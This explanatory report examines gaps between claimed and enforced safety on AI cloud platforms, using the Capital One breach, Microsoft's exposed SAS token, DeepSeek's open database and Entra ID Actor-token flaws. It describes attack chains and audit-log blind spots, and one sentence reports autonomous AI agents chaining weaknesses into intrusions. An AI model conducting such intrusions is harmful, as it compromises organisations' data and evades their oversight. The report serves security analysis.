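# Gaps between claimed and actual safety guarantees on AI deployment platforms

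## The difference between claimed, configured and enforced safety

An AI deployment platform is a cloud service that lets organisations use AI models without running the models themselves. A customer sends text or files over the internet, and a model on the platform's computers returns an answer. Two examples are Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Microsoft Foundry, part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both offer models from several developers, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

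The companies that run AI deployment platforms, and those that build products on them, promise that filters block harmful requests, that software and staff watch for abuse, that only authorised people have access, and that confidential data does not leak. Customers and regulators can seldom observe the running system, so they rely on these promises and on documents that describe the settings behind them. The system sometimes behaves differently from what the companies promised or the documents describe.

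### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from the company's documents. It hires a contractor to build the application, and the contractor picks a Claude model on Microsoft Foundry. Four organisations then affect every answer: Anthropic as model developer, Microsoft as cloud provider, the insurer as business customer, and the contractor.

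An employee asks what the company paid out for storm damage last year. The application checks who the employee is, searches the insurer's documents and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt, the text that goes to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The application then sends its own credentials to Azure, either a key or a short-lived token from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. If the application uses the same key for every employee's question, Microsoft can tell which application is calling but not which person typed the question. An input filter may scan the prompt, the model writes an answer, and an output filter may scan the answer. Logs record the call. Abuse monitoring, the provider's review of prompts and outputs for misuse, looks for patterns across many calls.

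Who runs each step depends on the model. Microsoft runs most of the steps for models it hosts, including OpenAI's. Its software filters prompts and outputs in real time. When it finds signs of repeated misuse, it may pull a sample for review, first by AI models and then by authorised Microsoft employees where necessary. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Anthropic operates, either on Azure's computers or on its own, depending on the option the customer picks. While Claude on Foundry was in preview, Microsoft told customers to configure content safety themselves because Foundry had none built in for Claude at deployment. Some Claude models have their own filters. Claude Fable 5, according to Microsoft, has extra classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden) on both input and output.

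| Step | Model that Microsoft hosts | Claude in Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Microsoft, using roles the customer assigns | Microsoft, using roles the customer assigns |
| Input and output filters | Microsoft, at configured thresholds | The customer, plus Anthropic's classifiers on some models |
| Running the model | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Activity logs | The customer, with Azure's tools | The customer, with Azure's tools |
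| Abuse monitoring | Microsoft | Anthropic |

### Three properties of one rule

The insurer has a rule that no confidential file may reach the model, but the model cannot enforce it. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* explains that foundation models have "no concept of access control" over the data they receive, so the application has to withhold any data the user may not see before it assembles the prompt.

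The *claimed property* is what a provider tells customers, auditors or the public its system does. Here the provider is the insurer, which writes to its policyholders that the assistant never reads confidential files.

The *configured property* is what the system should do according to its settings, policies or documents. In its security guidance for AI on Azure, Microsoft recommends sensitivity labels, which mark a file as, say, "confidential", and data loss prevention policies, which detect and block sensitive data in prompts. The contractor sets up both.

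The *enforced property* is what the running system did to the requests it handled during a stated period. If 40,000 requests went through in March and the application put a confidential file into three of the prompts, the rule did not hold that month, whatever the settings were.

The configuration can fall short of the claim. Perhaps the contractor applied the policy to the main document library, but the claims department keeps scanned medical reports in a separate store that the policy does not cover. Every setting would then work as written, but the letter to policyholders would be false. Enforcement can also fail when the configuration is complete. The component that reads the labels might stop for an hour and let prompts through unchecked, and the settings page would look the same throughout. A month without incidents does not prove that the control works, because nobody may have asked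 a question that would have drawn in a confidential file.

Amazon Bedrock's data sharing is an example of a system that now does less than its setting permits. AWS's help article *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Bedrock neither stores customers' inputs and outputs nor shares them with model providers. In June 2026, this stopped being true for all models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted Fable 5 had to accept a mode named `provider_data_share`, which sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic to be kept for 30 days with human review. An AWS documentation page from that period confirms the requirement. AWS has since changed the arrangement. According to the current version of AWS's *Data retention*, the same mode still unlocks the model, but AWS shares nothing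 with Anthropic, keeps the text itself for up to 30 days and does any human review.

An auditor would conclude from the setting alone that the customer's data goes to Anthropic, or from the help article alone that nobody stores it. For Fable 5, both conclusions would be wrong if AWS's current account is right, but that account is itself a claim. The settings also apply per Region (AWS's term for a geographic cluster of data centres), so a customer who chooses zero retention in one Region still gets each model's default in any Region where they haven't chosen a setting.

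### Whose job it is

Cloud providers divide security duties with their customers under a *shared responsibility model*. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on which services the customer buys.

With a rented server, such as AWS's EC2, the customer does most of the work. AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine among many customers, while the customer updates the operating system, maintains the applications and configures the firewall. With a managed service such as S3, which stores files, AWS also runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer manages the data, chooses the encryption and sets the permissions. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* lists data, endpoints, accounts and access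 management as the customer's responsibility for every type of service. Under that division, the insurer is solely responsible for its rule about confidential files.

AI services complicate the split. Microsoft divides an AI system into a platform layer (the model and the machinery around it), an application layer and a usage layer, and calls for a safety system in each of the first two. The platform's system filters harmful inputs and outputs, while the application's system inspects the material that goes into the prompt and the traffic with plug-ins and data connectors. A company that buys a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot gets most of this ready-made, but a company that builds its own application on a hosted model has to supply the application's safety system. An insurer could easily mistake the platform's filter for both systems, but a filter tuned to hate speech and violence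 won't block a medical report.

Providers concede that customers struggle with the scheme. Google Cloud writes that the scheme requires an in-depth understanding of every service a customer uses, that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration, and that responsibilities in handling an incident "aren't easily defined". Google has a commercial reason to say this, since it offers its own "shared fate" programme as the remedy, but the admission is against the interest of any cloud provider. An older article by the security-training organisation SANS, which discusses breaches from 2019, cites a survey in which 42% of organisations that had suffered a cloud breach named misconfiguration as a root cause. SANS adds that the public almost always blames the customer, although the provider is partly responsible for the complexity of the controls.

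All of these schemes have two main parties. Microsoft's general page assigns model hosting and platform safeguards to Microsoft, which is correct for the models it hosts itself but not for Claude in Foundry, where Anthropic operates the model. Microsoft's announcement of general availability for Claude in Foundry advertised "Azure-native controls" and stated further down that Anthropic runs the model and is the data processor. Both statements are accurate, but a customer who reads the first may expect Claude to come with all the controls that surround an OpenAI model on Azure.

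Several duties then become hard to place, including control over where the data goes. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) collected reactions from European customers, who mostly wanted to know where their data would go. Some had a deployment in Sweden, with a Swedish address, and discovered that its "Global Standard" type allows the model to run anywhere. InfoQ also reported that content flagged by automatic safeguards could leave Azure for review by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's current guide, however, flagged content stays on Azure infrastructure under the Azure-hosted option, and only data without prompts or answers, such as classifier scores and billing records, goes to Anthropic's own systems. But the Fable models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so where the data goes depends on which model the contractor selects from the same catalogue.

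Filtering is another example. According to a general page for the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft applies default safety to all models except audio models. According to the preview-era page on Claude, there was no built-in filtering. The two pages may date from different months, and the general page may not have been meant to cover Claude, but a contractor who read only the general page would reasonably tell the insurer that a filter was on.

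In April 2026 a customer asked on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum whose retention policy applies to data Anthropic keeps when a customer buys through Azure. The respondent cited Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic's data processing addendum and the applicable Anthropic services agreement, but acknowledged that the Foundry documentation did not clearly state what Anthropic retains. Tracing a request also involves both companies, so Anthropic asks customers who need support to quote two identifiers for the same call, one for its own systems and one for Azure's.

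If a medical report does reach the model, the insurer may find that all three companies can show their part worked: the contractor's search code fetched the report because it had no label, Microsoft's identity check correctly admitted the application, and Anthropic's classifiers correctly found nothing dangerous in the report.

### Layers and the ways they fail

*Layered safety*, or defence in depth, is the usual answer to worries about any single control. It means using several controls so that one can stop what another misses. AWS's public-sector blog lists the layers that shape what a model on Bedrock will refuse: the developer's safety training and acceptable use policy, and AWS's own abuse detection. Training changes what the model produces, and abuse detection may catch a pattern of misuse, but a use policy is a contract term and blocks nothing until somebody acts on a violation.

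Layers help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. The insurer might check for confidential files in the document search, in the finished prompt and in the answer. If all three checks read the same sensitivity label, a confidential file without a label gets past all of them. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Multiplying the checks' individual miss rates then understates the chance that a file gets past all three, so three mediocre checks may not combine into a very good one.

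A layer can be missing for four different reasons, and each leaves different traces.

A *misconfiguration* is a setting that leaves a system more open than its owner intended, like the policy that missed the store of scanned reports. A reviewer can find it by comparing the settings with what the owner intended. A *software fault* occurs when the settings are correct but the program does not carry them out, so only logs or a test can expose it.

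An *approved exception* is a deliberate decision by the responsible organisation not to apply a control to some user, request, component or period, and the people who rely on the control can learn of it. Platforms have many of these exceptions. Microsoft lets customers switch off content filtering for individual endpoints of one deployment type. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for a particular safeguards programme get zero data retention on certain Claude models until 31 December 2026, while AWS keeps everyone else's traffic for up to 30 days. Such exceptions may be sensible, but they make a claim like "we monitor all use" untrue, and readers who know that exceptions exist may still not know how much traffic they cover.

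An *undocumented exception* is one that does not appear in the material given to the customers or auditors who rely on the control. For example, the contractor might have left in place a test account that skips the label check, and told nobody. Even if a manager had approved the account, the exception would still be undocumented if the insurer had not been told, because the insurer would be relying on the control without knowing that the account bypasses it.

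Auditors describe part of this distinction with two terms, *design* and *operating effectiveness*. A control's design is adequate if the control would achieve its purpose when it works as described. Its operating effectiveness is whether it did work throughout a period. The label check may be well designed and still have failed every Sunday night. Some audit reports cover only design, and even a test of operation gives little evidence about requests outside its scope. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* states that outside auditors regularly test the effectiveness of AWS's security, meaning the part AWS is responsible for. Each party is likewise responsible for verifying its own controls, so nobody has checked the insurer's rule until the insurer arranges it.

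Much of what customers can look up is evidence of configuration. For example, Microsoft allows some customers to have the storage of prompts for human review turned off, and they can confirm this by checking that a property called `ContentLogging` has the value "false". This is better than a promise in a contract, but it shows only the setting, so a customer who wants to know what Microsoft's systems did with last month's prompts needs other evidence.

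The documented cases of such gaps are a skewed sample, because each became public when an attacker exploited it, a researcher reported it, a customer noticed something odd or the company disclosed it. The sample omits gaps that nobody noticed and the many controls that worked and went unreported. The cases can show in detail how a system differs from what the company promised, but not how often this happens. A company with several published failures may simply receive close scrutiny from researchers or disclose more than its competitors.

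## Cloud misconfiguration breaches: Capital One, Microsoft's AI researchers and DeepSeek

AI platforms run on ordinary cloud servers and storage, so they inherit security problems that predate AI services. The best-documented example is the Capital One breach, which did not involve AI. In 2019 an outsider copied credit card applications that Capital One, a large US card issuer, stored on AWS. Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, Krebs on Security (2019) reported. Prosecutors, a bank regulator, two senators and AWS have each described what went wrong, and they disagree mainly about who was at fault.

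### From a firewall to the bank's files

Capital One ran a web application firewall, a program meant to inspect a website's incoming traffic and block attacks, on a server it rented from AWS. A customer can attach a *role* to such a server, which is a set of permissions for the software running there. Instead of storing a permanent password, the software gets temporary credentials from the server's instance metadata service, which responds only to requests from that server.

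An error in the firewall's configuration let an outsider send a request through it and have the server carry out that request. This is called server-side request forgery (SSRF), and AWS later said it believed the attacker had used it. An FBI agent's affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) describes a file containing three commands. One obtained the credentials of a role whose name included "WAF" (web application firewall). Another used those credentials to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from any folders the role had permission to read. Capital One ran the commands itself and confirmed that they worked.

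A firewall has no obvious need to read credit card applications. According to Capital One, the firewall's role did not normally even list folders. But AWS's permission system could not detect that the bank had granted too much access, and it enforced the role as written.

One of Capital One's safeguards partly worked. The company had encrypted some fields, such as Social Security numbers, or replaced them with stand-ins, and it said that over 99% of the Social Security numbers stayed safe. Names, addresses, dates of birth and credit histories did not all have that protection. Counts of the exposed Social Security numbers range from about 120,000 in the complaint to about 144,700 in American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

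Capital One's logs recorded a first intrusion attempt on 12 March 2019 and the copying of data on 22 March. The bank learned of the theft only on 17 July, 117 days after the copying, when a stranger wrote to its address for security reports that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Capital One could then reconstruct the theft from its logs, and established that the firewall's role had opened one particular file only once in more than six months.

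In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. In its *Consent Order* (2020), the OCC found that in about 2015 the bank had failed to assess the risks effectively before moving its systems to the cloud. It also faulted the bank's network security, data loss controls and handling of alerts. Internal auditors missed "numerous control weaknesses and gaps", and the board did not take effective action on some of the concerns they did raise. In its announcement, the OCC (2020) added that the bank had been slow to correct the deficiencies, but gave it credit for notifying customers and repairing the damage.

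Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order does not mention the breach, so it does not prove that any particular missed alert or audit failure let the attacker in. The order establishes that auditors were examining the bank's cloud systems, but a short list of audit findings did not mean that the controls worked.

Other organisations had made similar mistakes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021), the defendant, who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016, built scanners to look for AWS customers with misconfigured firewalls and stole data from more than 30 organisations. The victims included a state agency, a university and a company that sells data protection.

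### AWS's share of the blame

An attacker can scan many customers for the same mistake, so the product that makes the mistake so damaging also comes under suspicion. Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon about this soon after the breach, and AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, replied on 13 August 2019. In the passages quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, Schmidt wrote that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He attributed the attack's success to an error in a firewall that Capital One had installed, and said that permissions the bank had set made the attack worse. He added that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and sold its own firewall that could block it.

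This follows the shared responsibility model, which leaves firewall settings and permissions to the customer. Yet in the same letter, AWS also promised to scan the public internet for signs of misconfigured customer firewalls, help customers set narrower permissions, and push for wider use of its tools for spotting unusual activity (O’Gara, 2019).

In October 2019, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Amazon, according to Nextgov's *Senators Push FTC to Investigate Amazon’s Role in Capital One Hack* (2019). They wrote that Google had built mandatory protection against SSRF into its cloud in 2013 and Microsoft had done so in 2017, while AWS had certainly known about the weakness since mid-2018. In the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, they concluded that Amazon "shares some responsibility"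 for the theft and argued that selling the service without the protection might be an unfair business practice under the FTC Act.

An AWS spokesperson called the letter "baseless". The spokesperson told CRN that SSRF was one of many steps the attacker took after getting in, and that other methods could have replaced it. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. Threatpost reported that security researchers were divided.

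The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint offers only limited support for AWS's point about later steps. The first of the three commands in the file obtained the credentials, and the other two depended on it. An attacker with the same foothold might have found another way in, but the file documents only this one.

The two sides' accounts are also compatible. The outsider could not have reached the metadata service if the firewall had been configured correctly. A stricter metadata service would probably have prevented the firewall error from yielding credentials, and narrower permissions would have prevented the credentials from opening the applications. Capital One controlled the firewall and the permissions, while AWS controlled the metadata service.

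AWS changed that service the month after the senators' letter. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* introduced a second version that gives out credentials only after the software has opened a session and received a secret token. Opening a session requires a type of request that misconfigured firewalls seldom pass on. AWS had studied other companies' firewalls and expected this requirement to stop the abuse "in the vast majority of cases".

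But AWS also described the old version as "fully secure" and left both versions enabled by default. An attacker could keep using the old one until the customer disabled it, and most customers were slow to do so. According to Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a company that sells cloud monitoring, 21% of the AWS servers in its data enforced the new version in 2023 and 32% in 2024. *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports that the share had reached about half by 2025. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* notes that Azure and Google Cloud enforce comparable protections by default.

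AWS began to change its defaults only in 2023, in March with a new release of its Linux operating system and in November with servers that customers launch through a quick-start page. In *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), AWS said that server types released from mid-2024 would use only IMDSv2 unless the customer turned the old version back on. Enforcement rose over the same period. Datadog's figures can't be used to separate the effect of the defaults from that of AWS's campaign to get customers to switch, but they do show that the safeguard had achieved little while it was mostly optional.

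AWS had a reason to wait, because a forced change would have broken some customers' software that relied on the old version of the metadata service. That is a good argument for keeping the old version available on existing servers, but a weaker one for leaving it on for new servers, where customers have less old software to protect and may never have heard of the service. A provider that knows about a common mistake and can make it harmless with a default is partly responsible for the breaches that follow when it doesn't. This does not excuse the customer, and the OCC had ample grounds to fine Capital One.

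### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

In the next case, Microsoft was both provider and customer, so it alone was responsible. Its AI researchers had published image-recognition models on GitHub with a download link that gave anyone access to the whole storage account where the models were kept. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 Microsoft employees.

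The link contained a *shared access signature* (SAS) token, a piece of text that grants access to whoever holds it. The token's creator chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. The creator's browser then signs the token with the storage account's secret key. Azure keeps no record of the signing because it happens on the creator's computer.

As a result, an administrator had no way to find out how many tokens existed, who held them or what they allowed. The storage account looked private on inspection, and nobody could enter without a key or a valid token. Token use was logged only if someone had switched on logging for that account. Even then, a token sitting unused on a public web page would not appear in the logs.

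Revoking a token was also hard. For the kind that Microsoft's researchers used, the owner had to replace the key that had signed it, which cancelled every other token signed with the same key. Microsoft points out that SAS tokens can be tied to a central policy and revoked through it, and Wiz recommends this for sharing files with outsiders. But the policy works only for a different kind of token, which the person creating the token has to choose in advance.

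According to Wiz, the token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it to 6 October 2051. Wiz also found that the token granted "full control", so visitors could delete and overwrite files as well as read them.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed that it received Wiz's report of the link on 22 June 2023 and had blocked all outside access by 24 June. It calls the token "overly-permissive" but gives no start date, expiry date or level of permission, so those details come from Wiz. If Wiz's dates are right, the exposure lasted almost three years. Microsoft says the messages were between two former employees and their colleagues, which is consistent with Wiz's count of 359 people. It also says the storage account held no customer data.

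The permission to overwrite files was a particular risk because the models were in a file format that can carry executable code. Microsoft's GitHub page told users to download a model and load it with a script, so an attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious copy and reached anyone who followed those instructions. Neither company reported that anyone had done this.

Microsoft regularly rescans all its organisations' public code for such links. The scanner had found this one, but the finding was marked as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It says it has also widened a related detection service, which it provides for GitHub's scans of public code, to flag any token with excessive permissions or an overlong lifetime. Throughout the exposure, Microsoft could truthfully have reported that its scanner covered all this code and had detected the link.

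Microsoft found no vulnerability in SAS tokens and blamed the way its researcher had used one, while Wiz considers this kind of token unsafe for sharing files outside an organisation. Both can be right, because Azure worked as designed but accepted a token lifetime of 30 years, when Microsoft recommends an hour or less. Trend Micro, another security company, reported finding a different SAS token connected with Microsoft that also allowed reading, writing and deleting, so the mistake was not unique to one research team.

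### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with its R1 model. That month, researchers at Wiz checked which of the company's systems they could reach from the public internet. They found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's page and its documentation. Within minutes, they also found a database that required no password.

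The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could run commands with full control over the database, and Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to take passwords and files from the server, depending on its settings. Wiz said it only listed what was there. It told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz published its findings in a blog post at the end of January (Fortune, 2025).

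It is unclear how long the database was exposed, and Wiz gave no start date. The entries went back to 6 January 2025, but the exposure could have begun months earlier if DeepSeek had deleted older entries, or later in January if the database was not open to the internet at first. Wiz also did not establish whether anyone else had accessed the database before it did.

No filter on the chatbot could have prevented this leak, because the exposed chats were copies stored in the logs. Providers keep logs partly to detect faults and misuse, but those records can also expose users' private information. A claim about the privacy of chats has to cover every place where the provider stores them.

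Large providers have made the same mistake. According to SANS, Microsoft left 250 million customer support records exposed on five misconfigured database servers for most of December 2019 and learned of it only when an outsider reported it. Microsoft later wrote that it had tools to prevent this kind of error but had not enabled them for that database. An outsider also gave the first warning in each of this section's main cases. Wiz's search of DeepSeek's addresses required no inside knowledge, and DeepSeek could have run the same search on itself.

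### What the statistics measure

The familiar claim that 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault, which seems to clear providers of blame, is a forecast from Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses on technology. Gartner's predictions for 2016 put the customer's share at 95% through 2020, according to Solutions Review's *95 Percent of Future Cloud Security Failures Will Be the Customer’s Fault*. Gartner (2018) gives a figure of at least 95% through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight*, a page advertising a product that looks for misconfigurations, quotes the forecast as at least 99% through 2023. Gartner's *Is the Cloud Secure?* gives 99% through 2025.

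Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) quoted that last version in March 2021, so it cannot be a count of what happened up to 2025. Any such count would also depend on how fault is assigned. Capital One's breach was the customer's fault under the shared responsibility model, but partly AWS's in the senators' view. Microsoft's leaked link would count as a customer's error, even though Microsoft also runs the cloud and designed the link.

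A former analyst wrote in Security Boulevard that the 99% figure "feels right". But the analyst argued that if nearly all failures happen on the customer's side, the division of work between providers and customers may need to change, because providers have more money, knowledge and staff for the problem than most of their customers do.

Recent reports do have data behind them, though they measure something narrower. Andrew (2026), in *2026 Cloud Security Index*, presents figures that the security company Intruder collected from 3,000 organisations over the 12 months to July 2026. They show the share of accounts with at least one problem of each type:

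| Type of problem | Google Cloud | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed services | 8% | 64% | 76% |
| Firewalls that let in too much traffic | 34% | 45% | 83% |
| Poor or absent encryption | 8% | 35% | 49% |
| Gaps in logs and alerts | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| Weak access controls | 87% | 90% | 97% |

These are counts of settings, most of which never lead to a breach. The most common problem on AWS, found in 87% of accounts, is storage that does not require encrypted connections, and Andrew notes that the attacks this allows are rare. For another category, "misconfigured services", the report gives Google Cloud's figure as 37% in its table but 68% in its text.

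Even so, the gap in exposed services is hard to explain by customer carelessness alone. Andrew attributes part of it to Google's more secure defaults and the heavier burden AWS puts on its users. Different kinds of customers may also choose different clouds, which could explain some of the gap. Weak access controls, the problem behind Capital One's over-privileged role, were more common at large enterprises (98%) than at organisations with up to 250 employees (87%).

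Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) uses data from thousands of organisations, all Datadog customers, mostly from September 2026. It cites a Google Cloud estimate that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. This seems to conflict with Google's own statement that most cloud breaches result directly from misconfiguration. Both may be true, since an attack can begin with a software flaw and succeed because of excessive permissions, but then any single percentage for "the cause" depends on which step the analyst counts. Datadog also reports that autonomous AI agents now combine exposed metadata services, over-broad credentials and other ordinary weaknesses in intrusions that last for days.

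When a customer sets up one of Azure's AI resources, Azure automatically creates long-lived keys, which anyone who steals them can use until somebody cancels them. The same Datadog report found that 97% of the organisations concerned had left this default in place, so an auditor who finds such a key on Azure cannot assume that anyone at the company decided to have one. On Amazon Bedrock, only 17% of organisations used the service's own API keys. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Azure figure covers organisations where keys are available and the Bedrock figure covers those where keys are in use.

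## Undocumented exceptions in Microsoft's identity system

Microsoft's own services used internal credentials called Actor tokens to act on behalf of users. Customers can cancel a long-lived Azure key they do not want, but they could not see Actor tokens, apply their access rules to them or switch them off. Until July 2025, a fault in an old interface also let an outsider use these tokens against almost any organisation on Microsoft's cloud.

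### Entra ID and its access rules

Entra ID checks who someone is before they open their email, a shared document or an Azure resource. When a person or program signs in, Entra ID issues a token, a piece of signed text that other services accept as proof of identity. Each customer has its own *tenant*, a separate area that holds its users, groups, applications and administrators. The most powerful role in a tenant is Global Administrator.

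Conditional Access lets customers set conditions for signing in. The insurer from the earlier example might require employees to confirm each sign-in on a phone, or allow sign-ins only from company laptops. A customer who applies such a rule to all users and all resources would expect it to cover every access to the tenant.

Microsoft encourages this expectation. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) describes the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, as working towards a state in which "every identity is verified, every access is governed". Microsoft presents this as a goal, not as a promise that no exceptions exist.

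### What Actor tokens escaped

Microsoft's services also need access to one another. When an administrator creates certain kinds of group in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, Exchange has to add the group to the Entra ID directory in that administrator's name, which it did using an Actor token. The tokens came from an older service that had officially been retired in 2018, according to Practical 365, a website for Microsoft administrators.

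Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, came across Actor tokens while studying companies that keep some of their email on their own servers. He writes in *One Token to rule them all* that an Actor token let Exchange act for 24 hours as anyone in the tenant, not just the person who had made a request, when it dealt with the service the token was for.

Conditional Access did not apply to these tokens. Microsoft's systems did not log issuing them. A service that held a token could impersonate users without contacting Entra ID again, so only the service receiving the token could have logged its use. Nobody could revoke a leaked token during its 24-hour lifetime.

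Rules written for people will not always suit traffic between machines, since a mail server can't confirm a sign-in on a phone. That reasonably explains some of the design, but not why the tokens went unlogged or why nobody could cancel them. Mollema thinks the design should never have existed. Microsoft had chosen it deliberately, but customers relied on Conditional Access without knowing about the tokens, which makes this an undocumented exception.

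### A fault that reached other tenants

In July 2025, while preparing talks for two security conferences, Mollema found that the Azure AD Graph, an old programming interface to the directory, did not properly check which tenant an Actor token came from. With a token from his own test tenant, he could act as users in another tenant, including its Global Administrator. He tried this only on test tenants he had permission to use. The flaw probably did not extend to Microsoft's separate national clouds, which have their own signing keys, but he could not test them.

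An intruder impersonating an ordinary user could have read people's personal details, the tenant's groups and roles, its Conditional Access rules and the recovery keys for encrypted laptops. Impersonating a Global Administrator would also have let the intruder change the directory and create new administrator accounts, then use those accounts to get into email, documents and Azure.

Careful configuration did not protect customers. The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the obvious setting to tighten, and the missing check was in Microsoft's code, where customers could not add it. Even if Microsoft had logged the issuing of tokens, the entry would have appeared in the attacker's tenant, where the victim could not have seen it.

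Reading the directory left no trace because the Azure AD Graph, unlike its successor, Microsoft Graph, did not log individual requests. Changing something usually did create an entry in the victim's audit log, but the entry made the change look like the work of a real Global Administrator. Mollema noticed that the entry paired the administrator's sign-in name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and he published a search for this mismatch. The search had to exclude changes to groups because Microsoft's services also used Actor tokens to make legitimate group changes.

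Mollema reported the fault on 14 July 2025. Microsoft released a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that it had resolved the issue. On 6 August it added a further restriction that in effect limited Actor tokens for the Azure AD Graph to Microsoft's internal services. It disclosed the fault publicly on 4 September in advisory CVE-2025-55241, and Mollema published his account on 17 September. A day later, Microsoft changed its rating of the attack's complexity from high to low, and the severity score is now 10.0, the maximum.

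### "Not exploited"

Microsoft's advisory, *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and requiring no customer action. Mollema reports that Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Practical 365 asked how Microsoft could know this if nobody had logged the tokens' use, and advised administrators to search their own logs anyway.

Microsoft may well have had records that its customers lacked, as it did in the 2023 intrusion described below. But Microsoft did not say in the advisory which records it searched or how far back they went. Without those details, "no detected abuse" is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially of whether anyone read data, because reading left nothing in customers' logs.

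A later case shows how much customers depend on what the provider tells them. On 20 August 2026, Microsoft confirmed that attackers were exploiting another Entra ID flaw with a score of 10.0, then withdrew the statement a day later, according to Fame Systems' *Entra ID Flaw Is Critical* (2026). Microsoft now lists the flaw as not exploited. The correction may be right, but news reports were still repeating the original statement in September.

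### The stolen key of 2023

Two years before Mollema's discovery, attackers did exploit a related weakness. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that includes industry members. The Board reported that investigators linked the group to China, and it judged the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

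The group had a Microsoft signing key, a secret that lets anyone who holds it create tokens that Microsoft's services will accept. Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for active keys that were getting old, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

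The consumer key could open essentially any Exchange Online account, although it should not have worked for business email. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one shared list, but had not adequately updated its token-checking software to distinguish between them. The Actor token fault was similar in that a receiving service accepted a token without properly checking where it belonged.

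The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's analysts had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which the department had only because it paid for a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had that licence. Access to the log would not have been enough on its own, since few organisations analysed it in detail and smaller ones would have struggled to.

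Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the other victims it identified, but it could not supply earlier records. The Commerce Department therefore had to rely on what Microsoft shared. Microsoft first told the department that the theft took place on 21 June, but audit logs it later provided showed access from 6 June. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft had initially suggested that tokens were stolen from phones and computers. The Board heard that Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun earlier than the date Microsoft had published.

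The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log, so in 2023 customers who had paid for that log in advance had access to the evidence. No licence would have given customers a record of someone using Actor tokens to read their directory through the old interface. The Board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge, and that the US government be able to order special reviews of cloud services it had already authorised.

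Microsoft's public explanation was also wrong for six months. In a post on 6 September 2023, it wrote that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

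Microsoft called the errors "not material", and the Board disagreed. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still could not show how the group had obtained the key. Customers who believe the provider has found and closed that route will assess their remaining risk differently than if they know it is still unknown.

### From the directory to AI services

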